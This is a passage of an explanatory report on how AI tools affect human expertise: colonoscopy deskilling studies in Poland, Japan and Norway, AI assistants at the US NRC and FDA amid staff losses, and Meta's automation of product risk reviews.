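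Another reason for caution is that detection with the AI on was lower than expected. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the Polish doctors had kept their skill and seen similar patients, the AI should have raised their rate from 28.4% to about 34%, but they reached only 25.3%. One explanation is that the device did little for these doctors, as studies of AI in routine practice have often found, and that the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% is due to chance. Another is that the doctors had begun to search less carefully even with the AI's help. A third is that something about the patients or the working conditions had lowered detection whether the AI was on or off, which would also explain some or all of the decline with the AI off.

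Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that doctors in earlier randomised trials may also have become worse at working without AI, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. Zhou replies that we would first need to know whether the doctors who worked without AI in each trial had used it before. If they had not, a loss of skill from using AI could not explain the benefit found in that trial.

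### Lost skill or changed attention

Even if the introduction of AI caused the fall in detection, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

The amount of practice the doctors still had supports him. After the AI arrived, they did almost half of their diagnostic examinations without it. They performed 648 of these unaided examinations, compared with 795 before, a drop of less than a fifth. They probably lost some further practice when the screening programme stopped, but they still had far more than the people in the experiments that Arthur and colleagues reviewed, who stopped doing the task altogether.

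Automation bias, the term Allan Tucker of Brunel University used in his comment for the Science Media Centre, does not fit well either. The AI was off during the examinations that produced the 22.4% rate, and the doctors could see that it was, so they had no advice to follow. But they may have developed a habit of waiting for the AI's boxes to appear and kept it when the AI was off.

An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) gives some support to this idea. Doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was running, and the doctors mistook normal lining for polyps more often. Two gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, described the experiment in a letter to the journal about the Polish results and concluded that doctors were looking for the AI's marks instead of searching for polyps. The experiment used video clips and measured gaze while the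 AI was on, so it does not show whether doctors continue to search less widely after it is switched off.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), another letter in the same exchange with the same title as the original study, suggests that doctors may be choosing to spend their effort elsewhere. It calls this "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may pay less attention to each frame of video and more to exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a growth. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. To check whether those skills have been preserved, a hospital would have to track performance with and without AI separately.

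Reallocation reasonably explains what happens while the AI is running, but it doesn't help a patient examined on a day without AI, when nobody does the part of the search that the doctor has given up. The Polish data also show no sign that the doctors gained elsewhere. After the AI was introduced, they found an adenoma in 24.0% of patients across days with and without AI, compared with 28.4% before.

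In their reply, the Polish team agreed that the study was meant to generate hypotheses and could not settle whether the effect is real, and they called for properly designed trials to find out. They also accepted a point by Levartovsky and Kopylov about flat growths called sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer and are harder to see. The adenoma detection rate does not count these growths, so the study might have missed a larger decline, though this is also untested.

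The disagreement about causes affects what a hospital should do. If doctors' attention has drifted, they might recover within days of being reminded to search the whole screen, but if they have lost the ability to recognise a subtle adenoma, they would need retraining. Testing the Polish doctors after a longer period without AI would help to distinguish these causes, but nobody has published such a test.

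### Three years of unaided results in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms, so the same doctors worked with and without it. To make the two groups similar, the researchers matched patients on their characteristics, which left 2,356 in each group. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

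The researchers used cumulative summation, which keeps a running score across a doctor's successive examinations to show whether performance is rising or falling. They split the doctors into two groups by whether they had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced. In examinations without AI, the stronger group kept improving over the three years and the weaker group showed no significant change.

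The Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is the closest comparison with the Polish study, because doctors in both alternated between working with and without AI. The Japanese doctors had also used AI for much longer, so a steady loss of skill should have had time to appear. But the study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI. Doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, which could hide a small loss. Tracking the trend after AI is introduced may also miss a quick drop in the first weeks if performance then holds steady.

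The editorial that accompanied the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called the results reassuring but noted that some of the team had developed the AI. It also mistakenly described the Polish decline as strongest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors were highly experienced.

In February 2026 the journal *Endoscopy* published a dispute about whether the Japanese results were as reassuring as they looked. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors had found more large adenomas and more cancers in the group without AI. They suggested that the AI may distract doctors with tiny growths that matter little. If so, a higher adenoma detection rate with AI might not mean fewer cancers later.

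In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team reported 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas (those closest to cancer) without AI and 72 with it. The groups were the same size, so the difference in high-grade adenomas is small. The difference in cancers is larger, but the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, and the team argued that doctors would be unlikely to need AI to see something that big. They thought the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching did not capture. This is plausible, but it also weakens the study's other comparisons between the groups. The trend in doctors' unaided performance depends less on those comparisons.

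Both sides accepted that nobody yet knows whether AI in colonoscopy prevents cancers. Their dispute is about how well doctors search with the AI on, so it does not directly address whether they lose skill. It does affect how a hospital should judge any loss of skill, because if many of the extra growths found with AI are tiny and harmless, a high detection rate with AI cannot make up for less thorough searches without it.

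### Taking the AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because Norway's national register already records this.

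| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group had a significantly lower detection rate after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Three of the experienced doctors had lower rates at the end and three had higher rates, which is about what chance would produce.

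The trial is larger than the Polish study and followed each doctor through all three stages, but it does not rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first stage and the last was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Starting from 28.3%, the lower end of that interval would mean a detection rate of about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland. The measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so the doctors could have become worse at spotting small ones without affecting the result. The AI had no visible effect on the experienced doctors' detection while it was on, so they may have mostly ignored its boxes, in which case they would have had little reason to start depending on them.

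Pedersen and colleagues suggest why their results might differ from the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any effect on attention might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. This would fit the view that the Polish doctors had changed their habits but kept their skill. However, the Japanese doctors were also still using AI on other days, and they showed no decline. Differences in patients, devices or the way each team measured detection may matter as much as whether the doctors were still using AI.

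Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo was an author of both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research groups. Together, the three studies make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely over the periods they covered. A smaller loss, or a short-lived one while AI is in regular use, is still possible. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then have all of them examine similar patients without it. It could also record where they looked and how long they took.

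### Doctors who learn with the AI on

The Polish result concerns doctors who had performed colonoscopies without AI for decades. Trainees who start with AI risk never-skilling, which means never acquiring the skill in the first place. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will not learn to scan the lining of the colon the way the best doctors do. According to Altal and colleagues, a trainee's detection rate predicts the doctor's performance after training and improves little afterwards, so early habits matter.

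AI helps trainees find more adenomas while it is on. Altal and colleagues combined five randomised trials covering 3,158 patients. Four trials involved trainees, and one involved qualified doctors with relatively little experience. AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 7 percentage points but did not increase the detection of advanced adenomas. Altal and colleagues caution that this does not show that training with AI produces more competent independent doctors, since the trials measured adenoma detection with AI assistance.

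Among the less experienced doctors in Norway, detection rose by almost eight percentage points with AI, then fell part of the way back after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found almost no difference between the last stage and the first (odds ratio 1.03). The trial therefore showed little sign that using AI had made the doctors better or worse at working without it. However, their unaided examinations at the end came an average of about 17 months after those at the start, and they should have improved with ordinary experience in that time. If the AI slowed their learning, this design could have hidden it. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage.

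The most encouraging result comes from a study in Poland by Orzeszko and colleagues. Three doctors trained with AI and three trained without it, each completing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor performed independently and without AI. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and serrated lesions in 12.5%, compared with 30.3% and 7.1% for those who had trained without it.

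These doctors may have learned from the AI to search more carefully. Their inspections lasted about a minute longer, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts during training encouraged thorough habits. If so, the effect was the opposite of what the eye-tracking experiment suggested.

The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Detection rates vary widely between trainees, from 14% to 36% in earlier research cited in the paper. Three slightly more careful doctors in one group could produce a five-point difference regardless of the equipment they trained on. The narrow confidence interval, from 2.9 to 7.6 points, mainly reflects the number of patients and does not remove this uncertainty. The result is still evidence against the idea that training with AI inevitably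 leaves doctors unable to work without it.

Nobody has yet established when trainees should start using AI. Lei and colleagues raised the question in a letter about the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's AI training curriculum. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026), who wrote the curriculum, agreed in *Reply to Lei et al* that the question needs more research. They said they had lacked the robust evidence to do much more than warn trainees about AI-related bias.

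## Two US regulators adopting AI while losing specialists

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US nuclear reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and medical devices. Both gave their staff AI assistants in 2025 while losing experienced people. Most of the people who left the NRC retired or resigned, some for better-paid jobs in the nuclear industry, and the FDA lost staff mainly to government cuts. AI did not cause these losses, but it could make them easier to accept, because an agency that finishes its reviews on time with fewer people has less reason to replace those who left. It could also make the losses harder to reverse if software takes over the work that new reviewers learn from.

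### What a nuclear licensing reviewer does

A company that wants to build a reactor must show the NRC that the design meets its safety rules. In its application, the company describes the plant, analyses how it could fail, and estimates how much radioactive material each failure could release. NRC specialists in fields such as fuel or electrical controls each review the part they know. They compare the company's claims with the rules and with earlier decisions, sometimes repeat a calculation, and ask for more evidence where they are not satisfied. They then write an evaluation explaining why the agency accepts or rejects the design. Operating plants need smaller reviews, for example when the owner wants to renew a licence or run the reactor at higher power (a power uprate).

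Reviewers and their managers also decide what not to review. NRC chairman Ho Nieh gave an example in May 2026, in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Some reviewers had become interested in a ventilation system near a reactor, and their managers told them to drop it because it could not change the conclusion about safety. This can save an agency a lot of time, but only if someone there knows which systems matter. The FAA needed similar judgement when it chose which Boeing reviews to delegate.

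### What the NRC uses AI for

The NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists uses of AI that the agency is implementing or developing. They include reviews of power uprate and licence renewal applications, environmental reviews, and reviews of "Nth of a kind" reactors, which repeat a design the NRC has already examined. Staff would also use AI to prepare inspections, summarise meetings and write first drafts. The plan argues that automating tasks such as document review frees staff for "higher-value oversight, inspection, and research activities". It does not specify how much of a licence renewal the software would handle, or which parts a reviewer would still read in full.

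The tools in everyday use are more modest. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) describes SimplifAI, a chatbot the NRC launched in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers questions using NRC documents rather than the web. In March 2026 the agency's public inventory had four AI entries, only two of them in use, and chief data officer Basia Sall said most projects were still pilots. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that in September the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, named SimplifAI and Microsoft 365 Copilot as its current tools. She said the NRC was still exploring how AI could speed up licensing, rulemaking and inspections.

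Sall has claimed larger effects, saying that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Her claim is hard to check because the agency was also changing its rules, its deadlines and the scope of its reviews.

Companies can use AI to write their applications too. In an experiment described in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, a Department of Energy team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day. The department said this normally takes a team four to six weeks. If companies can write applications this quickly, the NRC may receive more or longer applications, and its own AI tools may do no more than help it keep up.

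NRC officials say experts will check the software's output. Nicholas Buggs, the agency's chief enterprise architect, told a symposium that staff are "always validating" it. Carusone said the NRC wants employees to know when AI is appropriate, how to challenge its results, and when human judgement must prevail. The policy is sensible, but it depends on the agency having enough people who can recognise a wrong answer.

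### Who left the NRC

Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) a net loss of about 500 staff from July 2024 through June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. The periods overlap, so the figures largely describe the same people.

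Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article that defends the agency's changes, gives more figures that it attributes to GAO's full report. Staff fell 16%, from 2,957 to 2,477. About 740 people left and 270 joined, and the NRC dismissed only four. If Crowell and GAO counted in the same way, about 210 of the 270 hires came in the eight months that Crowell's figures leave out, so the agency almost stopped recruiting for more than a year. The article attributes this to a federal hiring freeze and says that by spring 2026 the NRC was again hiring more people than it lost.

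These totals cover the whole agency, including people who never reviewed an application. Crowell said the losses included senior executives and subject matter experts, and called those who had left "the very senior, most experienced folks". David Curtis, an NRC official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says* (2025), was less worried. He said that thousands of people had been with the agency for decades and that its core had not disappeared. "Thousands" is probably an exaggeration for an agency with fewer than 3,000 employees, but most of the staff stayed.

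Staff had several reasons to leave the NRC. Nieh told the senators that exit interviews mentioned private-sector jobs, long commutes and the wish to work from home full time. Crowell thought morale had suffered because staff noticed that commissioners now feared being fired for what they said. The nuclear industry was also recruiting, and according to Freedom Bunker, half of the outside parties that GAO interviewed had hired former NRC staff.

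The NRC had trouble keeping specialists long before it started using a chatbot. In 2023 GAO recommended that the NRC assess how well its recruitment and retention efforts worked. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to Nieh, shows that the agency had still not acted on a recommendation about incentives for posts that are hard to fill. In 2024 Congress gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses. By July 2026 it had used only the bonuses, awarding a total of $335,000 to 18 people. Officials told GAO that they first needed a planning tool to identify which specialists the agency lacked, but they had postponed the tool several times.

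### Faster reviews with fewer people

The agency's workload grew while its staff shrank. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the agency 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide on keeping existing ones running, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). The NRC charges companies for its reviews, and the order enforces the deadlines by limiting the fees the agency can recover. The order also led to more than two dozen projects to rewrite regulations, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). Those projects probably need some of the same experts as the licensing reviews.

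The NRC has met its deadlines so far. It issued a construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in less than 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. It renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months, its fastest renewal of that kind. Freedom Bunker reports that the agency approved construction of another new design, the BWRX-300, in 14 months, after once estimating 36. The article also quotes GAO's finding that most of the officials and outside parties interviewed were not concerned about the NRC's ability to ensure safety or review applications on time.

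These results are good evidence that the agency can still handle its present workload. Crowell told the senators, however, that the NRC was meeting its targets because it was dealing with applications more or less one at a time, and that several at once, for different technologies, would be harder. He also doubted whether it had the right skills for some of the advanced reactors it expected to review. Commissioner Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator, warned that people make more mistakes when an organisation pushes them to do complex work faster. Fast approvals do not show whether reviewers are making more mistakes, because a flaw missed in 2026 may not appear until the reactor has been running for years.

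Nieh says reviews are faster because reviewers now spend less time on matters that barely affect safety. When a senator asked whether the NRC had needed more safety staff to work faster without cutting corners, he said "not in all cases", though it might have to add specialists in fields such as fuel. He also said that any facility receiving an NRC licence "will receive a rigorous review". FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026) reported this assurance alongside the staff losses, but Nieh was answering a question about reactors that the Department of Energy had already authorised, not about staffing or AI.

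In October 2026, the NRC began allowing companies to support their commercial reactor license applications with tests and analyses from Energy and Defense Department projects, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared the rule would weaken independent oversight. The NRC replied that the rule delegates none of its decisions and that it will still review each application independently. This differs from the FAA's arrangement with Boeing, but NRC reviewers will need considerable expertise to judge whether a test they did not design or watch is good enough for a commercial plant.

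### The FDA's assistant and its staff cuts

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the FDA its trial results, laboratory studies and proposed label. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists then judge whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind commercial chatbots. The agency said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write computer code. It also said staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of trial protocols, the plans for how a company will run a trial.

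In December 2025 the FDA announced that it was giving employees AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. The possible uses it listed included reviews of products before they go on sale, inspections, and checks on products already sold. The agency said that using the agents was optional and that people would oversee them.

The staff cuts came before both tools. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA, one of its agencies, would lose about 3,500 jobs. It said the cuts would spare inspectors and reviewers of drugs, devices and food. The cuts could still affect reviewers, who depend on support staff and might choose to leave a shrinking agency. The FDA had also dismissed some medical-device reviewers in February and soon asked many of them to return. It later reinstated some of the people it laid off that spring. Unlike the NRC's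 retirements, these losses were partly reversible, because the FDA knew whom it had dismissed and could call them back before they settled elsewhere.

In July 2025 CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa, the agency's language model tool, invent studies and misrepresent real ones. FDA commissioner Marty Makary replied that he had not heard those concerns and that nobody had to use the tool. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, accepted that Elsa could make things up, as other language models do. The reports came from a few employees and don't include an error rate. The FDA may have improved Elsa since then.

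Still, the reports show what a reviewer has to check. If Elsa cites a study, the reviewer must confirm that it exists, read it, and decide whether it supports the claim. Omissions are harder to catch. If Elsa summarises 400 reports of side effects and leaves out three cases of liver failure, nothing in the summary looks wrong, and the reviewer can find the mistake only by going back to the reports. Rereading all of them every time would take up most of the time that Elsa saved. Otherwise, she needs enough experience to suspect that a drug of this type might harm the liver and to search for such cases.

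### How new reviewers learn the job

Replacing an experienced reviewer takes years. Commissioner Douglas Weaver told the senators that new NRC recruits go through a programme of about a year and a half, taking courses and spending time at a power plant. Afterwards, he said, they can begin to be productive but are "not fully qualified to do the work". An Inspector General found that the NRC took 148 days on average to hire someone, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Hiring and training together take about 23 months. If the NRC advertised a post on the day an 18-month review began, a newcomer hired through this programme would still be in training when the review ended. People with industry experience may qualify sooner.

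The same Inspector General's report found that a third of NRC employees were already eligible to retire, twice the government average. It also called the agency effective at keeping people with critical skills, so it probably predates the recent departures.

Trainees learn from courses, from colleagues and from doing the simpler parts of real reviews. The NRC's plan gives AI a role in several tasks that look suitable for beginners. Neither agency has published which tasks teach its reviewers most, so the right-hand column of this table is an inference from what the tasks involve.

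| Task in the NRC's AI plan | What a newcomer could learn by doing it without AI |
|---|---|
| Summarising documents | Which details matter and which are routine |
| Writing first drafts | How to justify a conclusion about safety |
| Reviewing licence renewals and power uprates | How the agency handled similar requests before |
| Reviewing repeat reactor designs | How to spot a change that affects safety |

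Suppose a trainee wants to know whether the NRC has ever accepted a particular way of testing a pump. Without AI, she might read six old evaluations, five of which accepted the method and one of which rejected it because the pump had to work at a higher temperature. SimplifAI could give her the answer in a minute, with a link to the most relevant evaluation, but she might never read about the rejected pump and so might not think to ask about temperature next time. This would be never-skilling, and her managers would have trouble noticing it because her reviews would be quick and mostly correct. The same could happen at the FDA with Elsa, since a junior reviewer can learn a lot about drug safety by comparing labels and reading reports of side effects.

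The software could also help people learn. Carusone hopes that it will let a newer employee "easily tap into decades of institutional knowledge". This would help at an agency whose senior people are leaving, where a trainee with no mentor might not otherwise know that the six evaluations existed. The accountants at AccComp relearned their work partly from old client records, and a searchable archive would have made that easier. However, an archive contains only what people wrote down, and a retired specialist may also have known which calculations companies tend to get wrong, or which questions to ask when an application looks too tidy.

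Whether AI helps or harms a trainee probably depends on how she uses it. Writing her own assessment first and then asking the software what she missed would give her both practice and feedback, but a tight deadline makes it more tempting to start from the software's draft. The NRC was already trying to shorten training before the latest deadlines became routine. In a 2025 staffing briefing, NRC managers described cross-qualification, which lets people qualified in one role train more quickly for another. The AI plan includes a tool to support cross-qualification for inspectors.

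Newcomers may also get less practice in the field. Senator Edward Markey said at the May hearing that changes to the NRC's oversight of reactors would cut inspection hours by nearly half. The NRC could still send trainees to plants, but they would have fewer inspections to join.

One commissioner saw a benefit in the departures because younger staff could take on larger roles and train the new recruits. Some will surely do this well, but they also have review deadlines to meet, and teaching takes time, as JATR warned about the FAA's Boeing office.

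### Whether the lost posts will come back

The agencies would have a reasonable case for using AI even if they could hire everyone they wanted. Specialists do not need to spend their days searching archives or writing up meetings, and faster reviews help patients waiting for a drug or a region waiting for electricity. In May 2025 an FDA official said that review tasks that used to take him three days took minutes in a pilot. Reviewers could become more expert if they spend the time they save on the hardest questions in an application. But an agency could also use that time to meet a shorter deadline or to leave a post empty.

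Some of the NRC's efficiency savings are already reducing its staff budgets. Nieh told the senators that efficiencies had saved the equivalent of 30 full-time posts in licensing and 40 in oversight. Freedom Bunker reports that officials told GAO new efficiency measures could reduce staffing needs by about 300 posts, more than half of the net loss. These figures support the idea that efficiency makes the departures easier to accept, but they do not show that AI is responsible, because the measures also include narrower reviews and simpler rules, and nobody has published how many of the posts AI accounts for.

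The NRC's proposed budget for fiscal 2027 would fund 2,606 full-time posts, 7% fewer than the year before, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). That is more than the 2,477 people it employed in June 2026, although the two measures are not quite the same, so the NRC seems to have money to replace some of the people it lost. Weaver said in May that the agency was looking for about 80 new staff and expected 30 interns. In November 2025 Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the Department of Energy who helped carry out the executive order, predicted that the NRC would grow as more applications arrived. The losses are therefore not yet permanent, and AI has not stopped the agency from recruiting.

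The NRC also has reason to be careful about hiring too many people. According to Freedom Bunker, the agency expected at least 20 applications for new reactors in 2007 and expanded to about 4,000 staff by 2010. It still took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and most of the other projects were never completed. The agency then shrank by about 1,000 people over 14 years, a decline that AI did not cause. Extra staff do not guarantee quick reviews, and the expected applications may not arrive this time either. But if they do, the NRC will need people whose training started about two years earlier. If software makes a small staff look sufficient while applications are few, the agency could start training people too late.

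To judge how many people it needs, an agency must know what its reviewers can do without the software. Neither the NRC nor the FDA appears to have published a test of this. The NRC's plan includes measures of productivity, AI adoption, workforce, data, governance, innovation and public confidence, but does not mention testing reviewers with the tools switched off. The NRC already makes reactor operators requalify regularly to show they have kept their skills. It could similarly test its reviewers, with and without SimplifAI, on old applications with errors deliberately added. This would be most useful while its licensing tools are still pilots, because many of its reviewers have so far worked mostly without them. Elsa has been available across the FDA since June 2025, so it may already be too late to get a clean baseline there.

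## Meta: automated review of product risks

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, checks its products for risks before launching them. In 2025 it began automating most of these reviews, and that October it cut jobs in the department responsible for them. Public information about these changes comes mainly from leaked documents and company statements, and none of it measures how good the reviewers are at their work.

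### Human review under a government order

Meta's reviewers used to consider whether a new feature could expose private information, endanger children or help harmful content spread. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, that people had done almost all of this work. Risk assessors had to approve a feature before its release, and part of their job was to debate how people might misuse the feature.

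Meta is required to review its products for privacy risks. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company, then called Facebook, of deceiving users about who could see their information, and Facebook settled by agreeing to run a privacy programme. In 2019 the US government alleged that Facebook had broken the agreement, and the company accepted a $5 billion penalty and stricter terms, which took effect in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). The company must now review every new or modified product, service or practice for privacy risks before introducing it, and record its decisions. It must give the written reviews to an independent assessor and, on request, to the FTC. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, the assessor examines the programme every two years for 20 years and may not base its conclusions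 on what managers say. The order does not require Meta's reviews of violent content and misinformation, so the assessor has less reason to look at them.

The earlier programme had serious weaknesses even though people ran it. The assessor's first report covered the six months to April 2021 and found that the foundations were in place but "substantial additional work" was needed. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause*, which cites that report, proposed barring Meta from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed that no material gaps remained. The FTC blacked out the details about privacy review from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how often the human reviewers missed a problem.

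### From questionnaire to launch

Allyn and Bond obtained a slide describing the new process, which Meta was expanding in April and May 2025. Suppose a team wants to let Instagram users share their location with friends. The team fills in a questionnaire about the project and in most cases receives an "instant decision". The decision identifies areas of risk and sets requirements, which might include deleting each location after a day. The team has to verify that it has met these requirements before launch. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. According to the slide, the product team decides whether to request this review, much as Boeing's employees made many certification decisions about Boeing's aircraft.

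Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision but said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". According to Sherman, people review their past decisions, write rules for the parts they can settle in advance, and have software apply those rules. For example, a new product might go through human-written rules on deleting data before a final human review. A person handles any issue that the software flags or the rules do not cover.

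Sherman's account and NPR's differ on how a case reaches a human reviewer. This matters because an automatic referral does not depend on a product team volunteering for a slower review. The accounts differ less than they seem to on whether software makes the decision. When software applies a rule that people wrote earlier, those people have decided the general question, but nobody has to consider the particular feature. If no human review follows, reviewers miss the practice they would get from reading the proposal, whichever account is more accurate.

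### What the 90% figure means

According to the documents Allyn and Bond obtained, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for product, had told staff that automating reviews and giving product teams more say in 90% of cases would "simplify decision-making". Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", keeping human expertise for new and complex issues, and auditing the decisions no person had assessed. Sherman called NPR's report a mischaracterisation.

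Both accounts could be right if nine in ten reviews are low-risk. The documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Sherman confirmed that the process would start with areas such as privacy, AI governance and youth protection. A sensitive area can contain many routine decisions, such as how long to keep a record. But Meta has not published a list of the decisions it treats as low-risk, so outsiders cannot check whether they are.

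*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes another Meta system whose approvals depend heavily on where the company draws that line. The system, RADAR, scores changes to the company's software for risk and can approve the safer ones automatically. When Meta raised the cut-off from the 25th to the 50th percentile of risk, the approval rate rose to about 60%. The rate rose because Meta let the software approve riskier changes, not because the changes had become safer.

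The 90% figure is also the upper limit of a plan, and Meta has not announced what share it reached. The figure counts reviews, so if people keep the difficult ones and those take longest, automating 90% of reviews would remove less than 90% of the reviewers' hours. The 90% in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) is a separate figure about the people who check users' posts.

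### Job cuts in the risk department

In an October 2025 memo, Protti told Meta's risk department that the company was cutting jobs there. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) quotes the memo from a Business Insider report. Protti wrote that Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process, and that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". A spokesperson confirmed the cuts, but neither he nor Protti said how many jobs were affected.

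The figure of more than 100 comes from the New York Times. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) summarises that report, in which insiders said that most of those leaving had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks ("integrity" is Meta's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods). According to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*, the Times's sources said that at least 100 people were losing their jobs or moving to different ones. Some may therefore still work at Meta, which could ask them to return to their old work.

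It is hard to tell how much expertise left with them. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists the affected teams as Product Risk Program Manager, Shared Services, and Global Security & Privacy. Some of these people may have organised reviews without judging the products, and losing them would do less damage to Meta's ability to review. The department's total size is also unknown, so 100 jobs could be a small or large part of it.

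Automation may not be the only reason for the cuts. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that Meta hired heavily in the early 2020s and may have needed fewer people after improving a disorderly process. It adds that the published parts of Protti's memo mention automation but not AI. The Week cites reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development. Still, Protti told staff that automation had reduced the need for their jobs. His statement links job losses to automation more directly than any evidence from the NRC or the FDA, although Meta has an obvious interest in presenting job cuts as progress.

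Meta made larger cuts in May 2026, laying off about 8,000 people and planning to move roughly 7,000 others into new roles, according to People Matters' *Meta promises no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 after cutting 8,000 jobs* (2026). In *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, Paul (2026) reported for Reuters that executives had considered shrinking some teams by up to 60%, and that Meta called off a second round of layoffs planned for November. By then, internal data suggested that AI agents were not raising productivity as much as the company had hoped. Meta would not identify the teams, so it is unclear whether the risk department lost more people.

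### Meta's account of the results

Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* described a programme with "AI at its core" in March 2026. The software fills in documents, finds the legal requirements that apply to a product, and scans proposals and code for problems while a team is still building. Monitoring continues after launch. Protti wrote that this makes reviews faster and more accurate, and that Meta wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default".

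He also wrote that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts double-check for accuracy. That sounds like more human involvement than in the 2025 slide, where a team could get an instant decision and launch without a reviewer. Meta may have changed the process, or Protti may have been counting audits of a sample of decisions as double-checking. A reviewer who examines every case after the AI gets far more practice than one who audits a few, but also risks automation bias.

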